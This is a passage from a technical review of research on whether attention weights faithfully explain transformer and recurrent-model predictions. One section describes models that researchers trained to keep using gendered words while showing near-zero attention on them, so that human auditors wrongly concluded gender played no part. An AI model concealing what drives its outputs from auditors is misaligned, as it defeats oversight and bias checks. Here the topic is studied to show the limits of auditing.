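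Next they measured how much the weights vary by chance. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared their weights with those of the original model. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For negative Diabetes cases they varied a great deal, so it is less impressive that an adversarial search can also find very different weights there. But if the heatmap for a patient without diabetes depends on the model's random starting values, a doctor shouldn't read it as a fact about the patient, because at best it describes one particular model.

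For a fairer adversary, they trained a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text its loss was

TVD(y_new, y_old) − λ · KL(α_new ‖ α_old)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights different. One set of parameters has to work for every text, so the model can't pick convenient weights for each. The method worked. With an average JSD of about 0.4 from the original weights, the new model's F1 was 0.906 on IMDb and 0.775 on Diabetes, so it lost nothing. For a given change in the output, Jain and Wallace's search had produced much more divergent weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that it considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated.

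Their full results support Jain and Wallace more than this suggests. On IMDb, a higher λ raised the JSD to 0.615, not far from the maximum, and F1 was still 0.905. On Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a similar divergence. So a trained model can reach the same predictions with very different weights for film reviews, but only to a limited extent for diabetes diagnoses.

In their last test, they checked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simple network that processes each word without context and made it average its word vectors using weights from elsewhere. They trained the rest of the network and compared its F1 scores under four sets of weights.

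| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned on its own, so they mark informative words. The adversarial weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb, but on Anemia they did as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that Anemia's test cases are mostly positive and tend to contain a few telltale words, which makes good weights hard to replace. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original there than on the other datasets.

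The IMDb column is the most informative. The adversarial BiLSTM scored 0.905, but its weights brought the simple network down to 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that adversarial weights are inferior, and they clearly are inferior as guides to which words matter. But it also means that a BiLSTM can classify reviews as well as ever with weights that are a poor guide to the important words, presumably because its states have already spread the evidence across the words. A model's good performance therefore doesn't assure us that its heatmap is good. The Diabetes comparison is less clean because the adversary that supplied the weights was a worse classifier to begin with.

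Wen and colleagues ran a similar adversarial study but looked at hidden states instead of words. Even in models trained to have divergent weights, the higher weights still tended to fall on the states that carried more information about the output. This is better evidence that the attention layer favors useful states than that a heatmap shows which words mattered, since an informative state at "was" may have gotten its information from "waste".

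Jain and Wallace showed that a recurrent classifier's attention weights alone don't justify a claim like "the model predicted negative because it attended to 'waste'", since other weights often give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary weights, and that searching for alternative weights separately for each text made the problem look worse than it is. Neither paper showed that high weights on particular words cause the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say earlier work had left that question largely unanswered, and their guided test instead measures whether the weights are useful to a different network.

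### Training a model to hide what it uses

Alternative weights become a practical problem if someone wants to hide which words a model relies on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to assign little attention to chosen words while still relying on those words.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed some of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender became a strong clue. A BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy with the gendered words and 93.3% without them. The manipulation cut the share of its attention on those words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. In BERT, the largest share of attention that any head gave the gendered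 words from the position used for classification fell from 99.7% to under 0.001%, and accuracy went from 97.2% to 97.1%.

The trick did not always work. In one task, the models judged the sentiment of a film review with an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence attached. When they had to hide their attention to the review, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed above 90%.

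Pruthi and colleagues also looked into how the models managed it. In a task of identifying gender from biographies, they set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, and the BiLSTM still got over 99% right. It had already passed the pronoun information to neighbouring states before the attention layer averaged them. A model without an encoder can't move information between states, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. During training, it had compensated for tiny weights on the pronouns by making their vectors longer, so that they still made a sizeable contribution.

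They repeated the experiment on translation, the task where a heatmap is most likely to be a good explanation. For English to German, attention on the aligned words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, but the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. Reducing that attention to 1.1% lowered BLEU to 20.6, still above the 14.9 of a model without attention. On artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence, some manipulated models shifted their attention one or two positions away from the right word. So attention that looks misaligned may still be useful to the model.

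To test whether manipulated weights would mislead people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students biographies with the attended words highlighted and asked whether gender had influenced the prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original weights and for none with the manipulated weights, although all the models relied on gender to reach about 96% accuracy. Asked to rate from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, they gave the original weights 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversary scored 1.00, because they tended to concentrate on one uninformative word.

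Only three people took part, but they agreed almost perfectly, and the result is hardly surprising because a reader who sees no highlighted pronouns has no reason to suspect that the model used them. Attention to "Ms." therefore gives an auditor a lead worth checking, but a lack of attention to it is no evidence that gender played no part. The models were deliberately trained to mislead, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

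### Constant attention in transformers

Most of these experiments changed a single layer of weights just below the output. In a transformer, changing the weights in one layer alters the vectors that every later layer uses to compute its own weights.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights of each head in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (three transformers of the same family, each in two sizes) with that head's average weights over many texts. Each model still mixed information between positions, but in the same proportions for every input. The researchers kept the rest of the model frozen, trained a small classifier on its internal vectors, and compared the scores with those of a classifier trained on the unaltered model.

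Replacing every pattern with a constant one lowered the score by only 8% on average over six tasks. Replacing half the patterns, chosen by a method that estimates which heads rely least on the text, had almost no effect and occasionally raised the score. The loss may be small because some heads do the same thing on every text, so a constant can replace them. In about 90% of the constant patterns, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% of the patterns put most of their weight on the special marker tokens that BERT-style models add to a text.

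The 8% figure understates attention's importance, as the scores for the smaller RoBERTa show. The last column is for a version in which every head outputs nothing.

| Task | Own attention | Constant average | No attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
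| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

On MNLI the frozen model scores 0.66 even when attention does nothing, so the heads add only 0.12. Making the weights constant removes 0.09 of that, so text-specific attention accounts for most of what the heads add on this task, but almost none of what they add on named entities. This fits the large drop Neely and colleagues saw on MNLI when they gave DistilBERT equal weights.

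Hassid and colleagues also found that models that performed better to begin with lost more performance, which suggests that stronger models make more use of text-specific attention. The models lost more on predicting masked words, the task they were pretrained on, than on the other tasks. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, because ELECTRA, a similar model pretrained on a different task, lost less on masked words. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting masked words, so its score had less room to fall.

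If a head's average attention pattern works as well as the one it computed for a particular text, then whatever is distinctive about that text's heatmap did not matter much. The experiment can't show this for a single prediction, though, because Hassid and colleagues measured average scores and trained a new classifier after each replacement, and that classifier may have learned to compensate for the change. The researchers also say that models fine-tuned for a task might use attention differently.

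The size of attention weights is not a reliable guide to which heads matter either. Kadem and Zheng report that when Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time, the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the ones needed for the task.

### Blocking particular connections

Some researchers have cut chosen attention connections and left the rest of the model unchanged. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out how a language model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 sentences that it had completed correctly.

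Setting the score s_ij to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of a layer stops position i from attending to position j in that layer. The weight A_ij becomes exactly zero, and the remaining weights rise so that they still sum to one. The experiments blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at once (nine of GPT-2's 48 and five of GPT-J's 28) because information might otherwise cross in the layer just before or after.

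Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words ("is owned by") lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the last position first collects what kind of fact the sentence needs, and later collects information about the subject.

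Geva and colleagues also checked what the attention layers wrote at the last position. For 68.2% of the sentences in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output ranked the correct answer first when converted into scores over the vocabulary. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. At the subject's position, the correct answer's average rank was about 1,000th, so the attention layers were extracting it and not just copying the top candidate.

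These results are the best evidence in this line of work that attention can explain what information moved and from where. Cutting connections at particular layers changes the answer, and those layers form a sensible sequence. But the experiment never uses the size of the weights. Geva and colleagues chose which connections to cut based on the sentence's structure, and judged whether a connection mattered by the fall in the answer's probability. A heatmap of the weights could at most have suggested which connections to cut.

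Blocking a connection in some layers doesn't undo the transfer of information through it in earlier ones. Geva and colleagues say that blocking many layers at once reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out. So a small effect doesn't show that the source word was unimportant, although a large effect does show that the connection was needed. Geva and colleagues also studied only sentences that the models completed correctly. The roles of attention and feed-forward layers may differ between models. In GPT-2, the early feed-forward layers contributed most to building up facts about the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which blocks the outputs of whole layers instead of single connections, finds that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more than the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

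### Raising attention to function words

If a large weight on a word means that the word matters, increasing that weight should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested a version of this on function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Average attention falls steeply with distance, and they had thought function words might relay context across a clause.

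They added a constant δ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in every head and layer:

A′_ij = softmax_j(s_ij + δ · [j is a function word])

The largest δ Dangal and Shakya tried was 2, which multiplies a function word's share relative to other words by about 7.4. They report that this raised average attention at function words by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse beyond 40, for a net effect near zero. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 got worse, by up to 5 points. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it, and that function words help through the information stored in their vectors.

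The evidence for this conclusion is thin. They checked the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while most of the important null results are at 40 to 90. The starting value they give for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is also their average for all tokens five positions back, so the rise may not be specific to function words. They don't say what the percentage points measure. Elsewhere in the paper, "degradation" is the fall in attention itself, and if it means that here too, the experiment provides little evidence about predictions. Each LLaMA result comes from only two random seeds, the models are small by current standards, and all the text is English Wikipedia cut to 512 tokens. A uniform push on every head could also help some heads and harm others.

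Their other evidence supports the same conclusion but has its own gaps. Inserting a comma at a likely clause boundary damaged GPT-2's predictions at 80 tokens about a quarter as much as inserting a random content word. A new comma gets its own vector, while extra attention to an old comma leaves that comma's vector unchanged, so they infer that the vector is what matters. But they inserted the random words at random positions, so the difference could be partly due to position.

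They also tested whether models whose attention fades faster with distance are worse at retrieving a name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA did so in 58.5%. Attention fades faster in LLaMA, but the two models did equally well at 10 tokens and both improved with distance, the opposite of what we would expect if fading attention hurt retrieval.

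If Dangal and Shakya are right, methods that save memory by discarding the tokens that have received the least attention are risky in practice, because a token with small weights may still hold information the model needs. They suggest comparing such methods with ones based on the tokens' vectors, but did not run the comparison.

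## Proofs that different weights can give the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights, and the ones they found changed the output slightly. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that when a transformer head reads a long enough text, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same head output, so switching between them changes nothing later in the network. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

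### Three tokens

Suppose each value vector is a single number, and a head reads three tokens with values 1, 2 and 3. Equal weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) give an output of 2. So do (0.5, 0, 0.5), since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), since 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2. A heatmap of the first set of weights would be flat, the second would highlight the first and last tokens, and the third would highlight the middle token.

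The three differ only by multiples of (1, −2, 1), which takes weight from the middle token and shares it between the other two. Adding this vector changes the output by 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 and changes the sum of the weights by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Starting from equal weights, adding one sixth of it gives the second set, and subtracting 7/30 of it gives the third. (A softmax never produces an exact zero, but (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) also gives 2.)

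### The general case

Let a text have n tokens, let each value vector v_j have d entries, and let a_1 to a_n be the weights at one reading position. We want changes δ_1 to δ_n that leave the output alone and still give valid weights. There are three conditions:

1. Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0, so that the output stays the same. This is d equations, one for each entry of the value vectors. Their solutions make up the null space of the value matrix (strictly, its left null space). With n unknowns and d equations, it has at least n − d dimensions.
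2. Σ_j δ_j = 0, so that the weights still sum to 1. This adds one equation and leaves at least n − d − 1 dimensions.
3. a_j + δ_j ≥ 0 for every token. Softmax weights are all above zero, so any solution to the first two conditions will do once we scale it down far enough.

Whenever n is greater than d + 1, infinitely many other sets of weights give the same output. In the example, n is 3 and d is 1, so the weights can vary along one dimension, in the direction (1, −2, 1).

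In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, and a text can have up to 512 tokens. At 512 tokens, the weights at each position can change in at least 447 independent directions without changing the head's output. With 64 tokens or fewer, there are no such directions unless some value vectors are linear combinations of others.

*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (Joshi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to long contexts. To keep every possible weighting of a million tokens distinct, a layer would need vectors with about a million entries. The paper argues from this that models should attend to only a few tokens at each step. The theorem alone doesn't justify that, because a head needs to pass on a useful average, not a record of its weights. The experiments are better evidence. When Qwen3.5-27B attended only to the 2% of tokens with the highest weights, it stayed within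 two points of its normal score on retrieval, mathematics and coding tests. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38 on a retrieval test. In the larger model, at least, the tokens with large weights seem to supply nearly all the information these tasks need.

### How far the alternatives can stray

The proof shows that alternative weights exist, but they may be close to the original ones. Brunner and colleagues note that a weight close to zero can't be lowered much. If the head in the example has weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), its output is 1.15, and the alternatives range only from (0.85, 0.15, 0) to (0.925, 0, 0.075). All of them put at least 85% of the weight on the first token. If the head puts all its weight on the first token, there is no alternative, because no other weighted average of 1, 2 and 3 equals 1.

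Longer texts allow more ways to change the weights without changing the output. For instance, weight can move freely between two tokens with the same value vector. But infinitely many alternatives can still all give nearly the same heatmap, and the theorem doesn't distinguish this case from one where the heatmaps differ substantially.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting the weights into two parts, one inside the null space and one perpendicular to it. The first part has no effect on the output. They call the second effective attention:

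A_eff = A − (projection of A onto the null space of the value matrix)

All weightings with the same output have the same effective attention. It need not sum to 1, and some entries can be negative.

In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them falls as texts get longer. BERT's ordinary weights peak in the middle layers on the separator, a marker token at the end of each sentence, but this peak disappears in effective attention. This fits earlier gradient evidence that attending to the separator has almost no effect. In one layer 4 head, removing the null-space part brought out a link from the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away, both connected with the teenagers the passage is about. Brunner and colleagues warn against reading much into that one example.

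Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested effective attention more widely. They fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks, computed effective attention from the singular value decomposition of each head's value matrix, and sorted the patterns with a classifier from an earlier study. On a paraphrase task (MRPC), the share of patterns with vertical stripes, where every position attends to the same few tokens, fell from 31.8% with raw attention to 13.0% with effective attention. The share with blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence, rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. Three of the other tasks showed similar shifts, while sentiment classification changed little. The separator token and punctuation lost weight in the last layer on most tasks, and nouns, pronouns and verbs gained it. The classification token, a marker at the start of the text, kept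 its weight, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' example.

These shifts are puzzlingly large. Brunner and colleagues report that the paraphrase pairs in MRPC's development set average 58 tokens, so for many of them effective attention should equal ordinary attention. If the texts were padded with blank tokens to the 128-token limit, the padding would enlarge the null space and could account for part of the change. The classifier was also trained on ordinary attention patterns, which, unlike effective attention, cannot have negative entries.

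Researchers also disagree about which part to strip out. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that weights which don't sum to 1 are hard to interpret. They remove only changes that also keep the sum fixed, and call the result efficient attention. They claim to prove that it is never negative, but the proof fails on the three-token example:

| Head's weights | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
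|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 2 | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.15 | (0.08, 0.16, 0.25) | (0.76, 0.33, −0.09) |

Each method gives the same answer for all of the first three rows, as intended, but the two methods' answers differ. In the last row, the head took 90% of its average from the first token, yet effective attention ranks the third token highest. This is because effective attention depends only on the head's output and value vectors. It is the list of numbers with the smallest norm that would produce that output, whatever weights the head used. When value vectors have a single entry, it always ranks tokens by their values. Real heads have value vectors with 64 entries, which should make the distortion milder but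 not remove it. Effective attention can show that a large weight had no effect, as with the separator, but it is a poor guide to where the head got its information.

### Whether the model could have produced the alternatives

Brunner and colleagues treat the weights as free numbers, but a head computes them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, asked which alternative weights a head could produce. The table of scores for a text is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. If queries and keys have 64 entries, this table has a rank of at most 64, meaning that every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer rows. Taking logarithms of a set of weights recovers the scores, up to a constant for each reading position, so we can check whether their rank is low enough for a head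 to produce them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative weight tables for each, following Brunner and colleagues' recipe. Every table needed scores with a rank above 64, so no head of size 64 could have produced any of them. This weakens Brunner and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it, because random alternatives are the least likely to have low rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that suitable low-rank alternatives exist for the raw scores before the softmax. They conclude that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues thought, but still not reliably unique.

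They also built transformers whose value vectors have 512 entries, so that the null space stays empty for longer texts. In practice it stayed empty only up to about 380 tokens, probably because related words have similar vectors. This design did not reduce accuracy on ten classification tasks. However, models whose keys had a single entry usually did as well as any other, which suggests that these tasks require little from attention.

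### One text or all texts

A head that can produce an alternative weighting on one text must compute queries and keys the same way on every other text. Suppose we replace the middle token in the example with one that has the same key but a value of 5. The three weightings that all gave 2 now give 3, 2 and 4.4. They were interchangeable only on the first text, so the head's behaviour on other texts depends on which one it uses.

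Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) proved in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that two different settings of the scores and values in a single softmax attention layer almost always compute different functions. They conjectured an equivalent result for deep networks, and Konda (2026) proved it for softmax in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. In a stack of single-head softmax attention layers, the outputs over all possible inputs almost always determine every layer's scores, and therefore the attention weights on every input. The exceptions include stacks in which one layer makes all the token vectors identical. Later layers then average copies of the same vector, so their weights can't affect the output.

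This theorem doesn't cover real transformers, because Konda's networks have no residual stream, feed-forward layers or masks, and only one head per layer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that even unlimited tests of inputs and outputs can't always determine the parameters of a multi-head layer, although they can if the heads work in mutually perpendicular subspaces. For example, two heads with identical patterns could split their combined contribution in any proportion without changing the layer's output.

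Even parameters that are determined in principle may not be recoverable in practice. In one of Konda's tests, where every parameter but one was known, output noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00000016 pushed the typical error in the last parameter above 100%. Konda traces this to repeated averaging, which makes token vectors more alike at each layer, so deeper layers' scores have less and less effect on the output.

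We can print the weights of any model we can run. The theorems are about whether different weights would have given the same output. This matters because, as Naim and Asher explain, a faithful explanation should support the claim that if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different too. Brunner and colleagues showed that, for a single long text, this claim is false for some changes to the weights. It remains true for most changes, because only those inside the null space leave the output unchanged.

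### Many patterns for one task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied separately trained models instead of alternative weights in one model. The models had to predict the next symbol in strings of properly nested brackets. A closing bracket must match the most recent one still open, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when the matching bracket arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that resembled a stack, with each position attending to the last unclosed bracket.

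Wen, Liu and colleagues proved that the pattern needn't look like that. They considered two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. To be optimal on strings of every length, the second layer must satisfy what they call the balance condition, under which the weighted value vectors of a matched pair cancel:

A_open · v_open + A_close · v_close = 0

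The layer normalisation that follows removes each vector's mean, so the pair only has to cancel after that. If a matched pair such as "()" did not cancel, inserting it repeatedly would build up a remainder that outweighed everything else, including the evidence about which bracket is still open. The model would then fail on a long enough string. Given suitable embeddings and a large enough feed-forward network, the balance condition is also sufficient.

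Attending equally to every position satisfies the condition. If each opening bracket and its partner have opposite value vectors, they cancel in a plain average and only the unclosed brackets remain. Their vectors carry type and depth, so the feed-forward network can pick out the innermost one. Such a model solves the task perfectly with a uniform heatmap, because all the structure is in the value vectors. Models trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy. A second theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal. In these, the remainder after a matched pair cancels must shrink in proportion as the strings get longer, which still permits many different attention patterns.

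They trained two-layer, single-head transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on a test string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it. Random patterns differed by 2.85.

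The theorem assumes a restricted first layer, but the large differences between runs came from ordinary models, whose first layer can mix context freely. When the researchers used the restricted layer with one particular embedding, the difference fell to 0.24. So although the theorem permits great variety, training from different starting points produced little of it in that setup. Changing the embedding or the learning rate still changed the patterns. The ordinary models also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not all learned the correct rule, and some of the variety may reflect different mistakes. Penalising unbalanced pairs during training improved accuracy on long strings.

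Konda's uniqueness theorem doesn't conflict with this, because the bracket models have feed-forward layers that can make up for a different pattern. These results are strong evidence against inferring a model's method from its attention pattern and its success at a task, but much weaker evidence against using the pattern to describe one particular model, since a second model that works differently doesn't change what the first one did. The problem also isn't specific to attention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that in small networks several different circuits could each reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Much of the work that tries to improve on attention heatmaps would therefore also fail a requirement that explanations be unique.

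## Where a head looks and what it moves

A transformer could solve the bracket task perfectly with uniform attention weights because its value vectors held all the structure. Every attention head has this division between where it takes information from and what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues made the division exact by rearranging the head's arithmetic.

### Two circuits in one head

Stack the vectors for a text into a table X, with one row per position. Mixing by the attention weights combines rows, while multiplying by W_V and W_O only changes the entries within each row. These two kinds of operation give the same result in either order, so W_V and W_O merge into one matrix:

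output = A X (W_O W_V)ᵀ

Elhage and colleagues write this as (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, where the symbol ⊗ indicates that A acts across positions and W_O W_V acts on each position's vector. The attention pattern depends on a second merged matrix. If we leave out the constant √d_k,

A = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ), with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A head's behavior depends on two matrices. The QK circuit, W_QK, sets where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, sets what it writes when it attends to a token. Two heads in the same layer with the same QK circuit have identical attention heatmaps on every text, even if their OV circuits differ.

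In a transformer with one attention layer and nothing else, we can follow both circuits all the way to the tokens. The logit of a possible next token b at position i is

logit(b) = D(b, t_i) + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · C^h(b, t_j)

Here t_j is the token at position j. D is the direct path from the current token to the output, which can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". C^h(b, t) is the OV circuit of head h expressed in terms of vocabulary tokens, and gives the amount that an attention weight of 1 on token t adds to the logit of b.

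Suppose three heads have the same attention heatmap, with a weight of 0.9 on "Paris". The first head's OV circuit copies with strength 2, so C("Paris", "Paris") = 2 and the head raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The second head's OV circuit suppresses with strength 2, so the entry is −2 and the head lowers the logit by 1.8. If "Paris" starts at a probability of 0.50 and the other logits stay fixed, the first head raises its probability to 0.86 and the second lowers it to 0.14. The third head might leave the logit of "Paris" unchanged and raise the logit of "France".

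People who read a heatmap as an explanation usually assume the first case, in which attending to a word makes the model more likely to act on it. This was a reasonable guess for the small model that Elhage and colleagues studied. They tested for copying using the eigenvalues of C, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and judged that 10 of the 12 heads copied significantly. They warn that the test is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them.

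The split also limits what one head can do. The current token affects how much weight a source token gets, but not how the source token affects the output once that weight is set. For example, a head that has learned to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay" will also push the model towards the wrong pairings, "in bay" and "at mind". Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were common in their one-layer models. A heatmap would show a sensible weight on "keep" in every case.

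### Freezing the attention patterns

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. Run an attention-only model on a text and record every head's pattern. Then run it again with the recorded patterns in place of the softmax. The weights are now constants, and everything else in the model is matrix multiplication and addition, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. (Real models also rescale each vector before every layer, and the scale has to stay fixed too.)

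With the attention patterns frozen, the logit is the sum of an exact contribution from each token. There are no interactions between tokens to divide up. In a heatmap over a whole network, "not bad" is so hard to explain because the effect of the interaction has to be divided between the two words.

But the frozen model shows only what each token contributed given where the heads attended, which is less than most people want to know. If we deleted "Paris", the real model would compute new attention patterns, while the frozen one would keep the old ones. Jain and Wallace's gradients have the same limit because they held the attention weights fixed.

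Freezing attention patterns has become a standard research tool. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They replaced the feed-forward layers with features, which are directions in the model's activations that mostly stand for recognisable concepts. They then froze the attention patterns so that the influence of one feature on another was linear, and produced a graph of these influences from the input to the output.

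On some texts, the graph correctly shows which earlier token an answer came from but not why the model attended to that token, which is what we want to know. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". When the model picked "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the list of options. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

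### Three ways for heads to combine

This is also how Elhage and colleagues respond to the dispute over attention as explanation, for attention-only models. When a head acts alone, reading only the original tokens and writing straight to the output, we can interpret its attention pattern directly, and the OV circuit gives its effect on the logits. Patterns can mislead when heads combine, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. A later head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and an earlier head may have changed any of the three by writing to that stream.

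Take one head in each of two layers. Let e_j be the vector for token j before any attention, A¹ and A² the two patterns, and M¹ and M² the two OV circuits. After the first layer, the vector at position i is

x_i = e_i + Σ_k A¹_ik M¹ e_k

The second head's score for attending from i to j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Putting the expression for x into both places gives four terms:

- e_iᵀ W_QK e_j, which involves only the two tokens
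- Σ_k A¹_ik (M¹ e_k)ᵀ W_QK e_j, where the first head has changed the query
- Σ_k A¹_jk e_iᵀ W_QK M¹ e_k, where the first head has changed the key
- a fourth term in which it has changed both

**Query composition.** In "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", an earlier head at the final "to" attends to the second "John" and records at the "to" position that John has already appeared twice. A later head uses this in its query at the same position and attends to "Mary". Its heatmap highlights "Mary" but not the second "John", even though changing that word to "Mary" would move the weight to the first "John". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces a real example in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Head 6 in layer 8 contributes most to the part of the query that makes head 10 in layer 11 attend to "Mary", and head 10 then suppresses the names it attends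 to.

**Key composition.** In the "Aunt Sally" text, the earlier head attends from each token to the one before it. At "Sally", it writes that the previous word was "Aunt". When the text reaches the second "Aunt", the later head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it. Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head and use it to show that an attention pattern can be both informative and misleading. On many tokens, saying that the head attended to an earlier word and predicted it would recur is a good explanation. But the head attended to "Sally" because the first "Aunt" came before it, and that "Aunt" may have almost no weight in the head's pattern. The earlier head's pattern looks like useless bookkeeping, even though the later head depends on what the earlier head writes.

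Gradient attribution can also miss the first "Aunt", as Elhage and colleagues point out. The derivative of a softmax weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when A is 0.99. When an induction head's attention weight is close to 1, a small change in the key hardly changes the weight, so gradient attribution assigns little importance to the word that formed the key.

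**Value composition.** In "The cat slept because it was tired", suppose the earlier head, at "it", puts a weight of 0.9 on "cat". The later head, at "tired", puts 0.8 on "it". Part of what it collects there is what the earlier head brought from "cat". Substituting x into the later head's output gives

output at i = Σ_j A²_ij M² e_j + Σ_k (A²A¹)_ik M²M¹ e_k

The second sum has the same form as a single head whose pattern is the matrix product A²A¹ and whose OV circuit is M²M¹. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its weight from "tired" to "cat" includes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, even if the later head's own weight on "cat" is zero. Virtual heads can do things that single heads rarely do. For example, if one head finds the subject of a clause and another finds the previous clause, together they can find the subject of the previous clause.

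The product pattern alone is no better an explanation than an ordinary attention pattern. If the later head's OV circuit does not read from the directions the earlier head writes to, M²M¹ is close to zero and a virtual weight of 0.72 moves almost nothing.

A model with frozen attention patterns still includes value composition, because a virtual head is then just a product of constants. It leaves out query and key composition, which act by changing the patterns. That is why the graph for "Aunt Sally" could show that "Sally" moved but did not include the first "Aunt".

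### How much composition is there?

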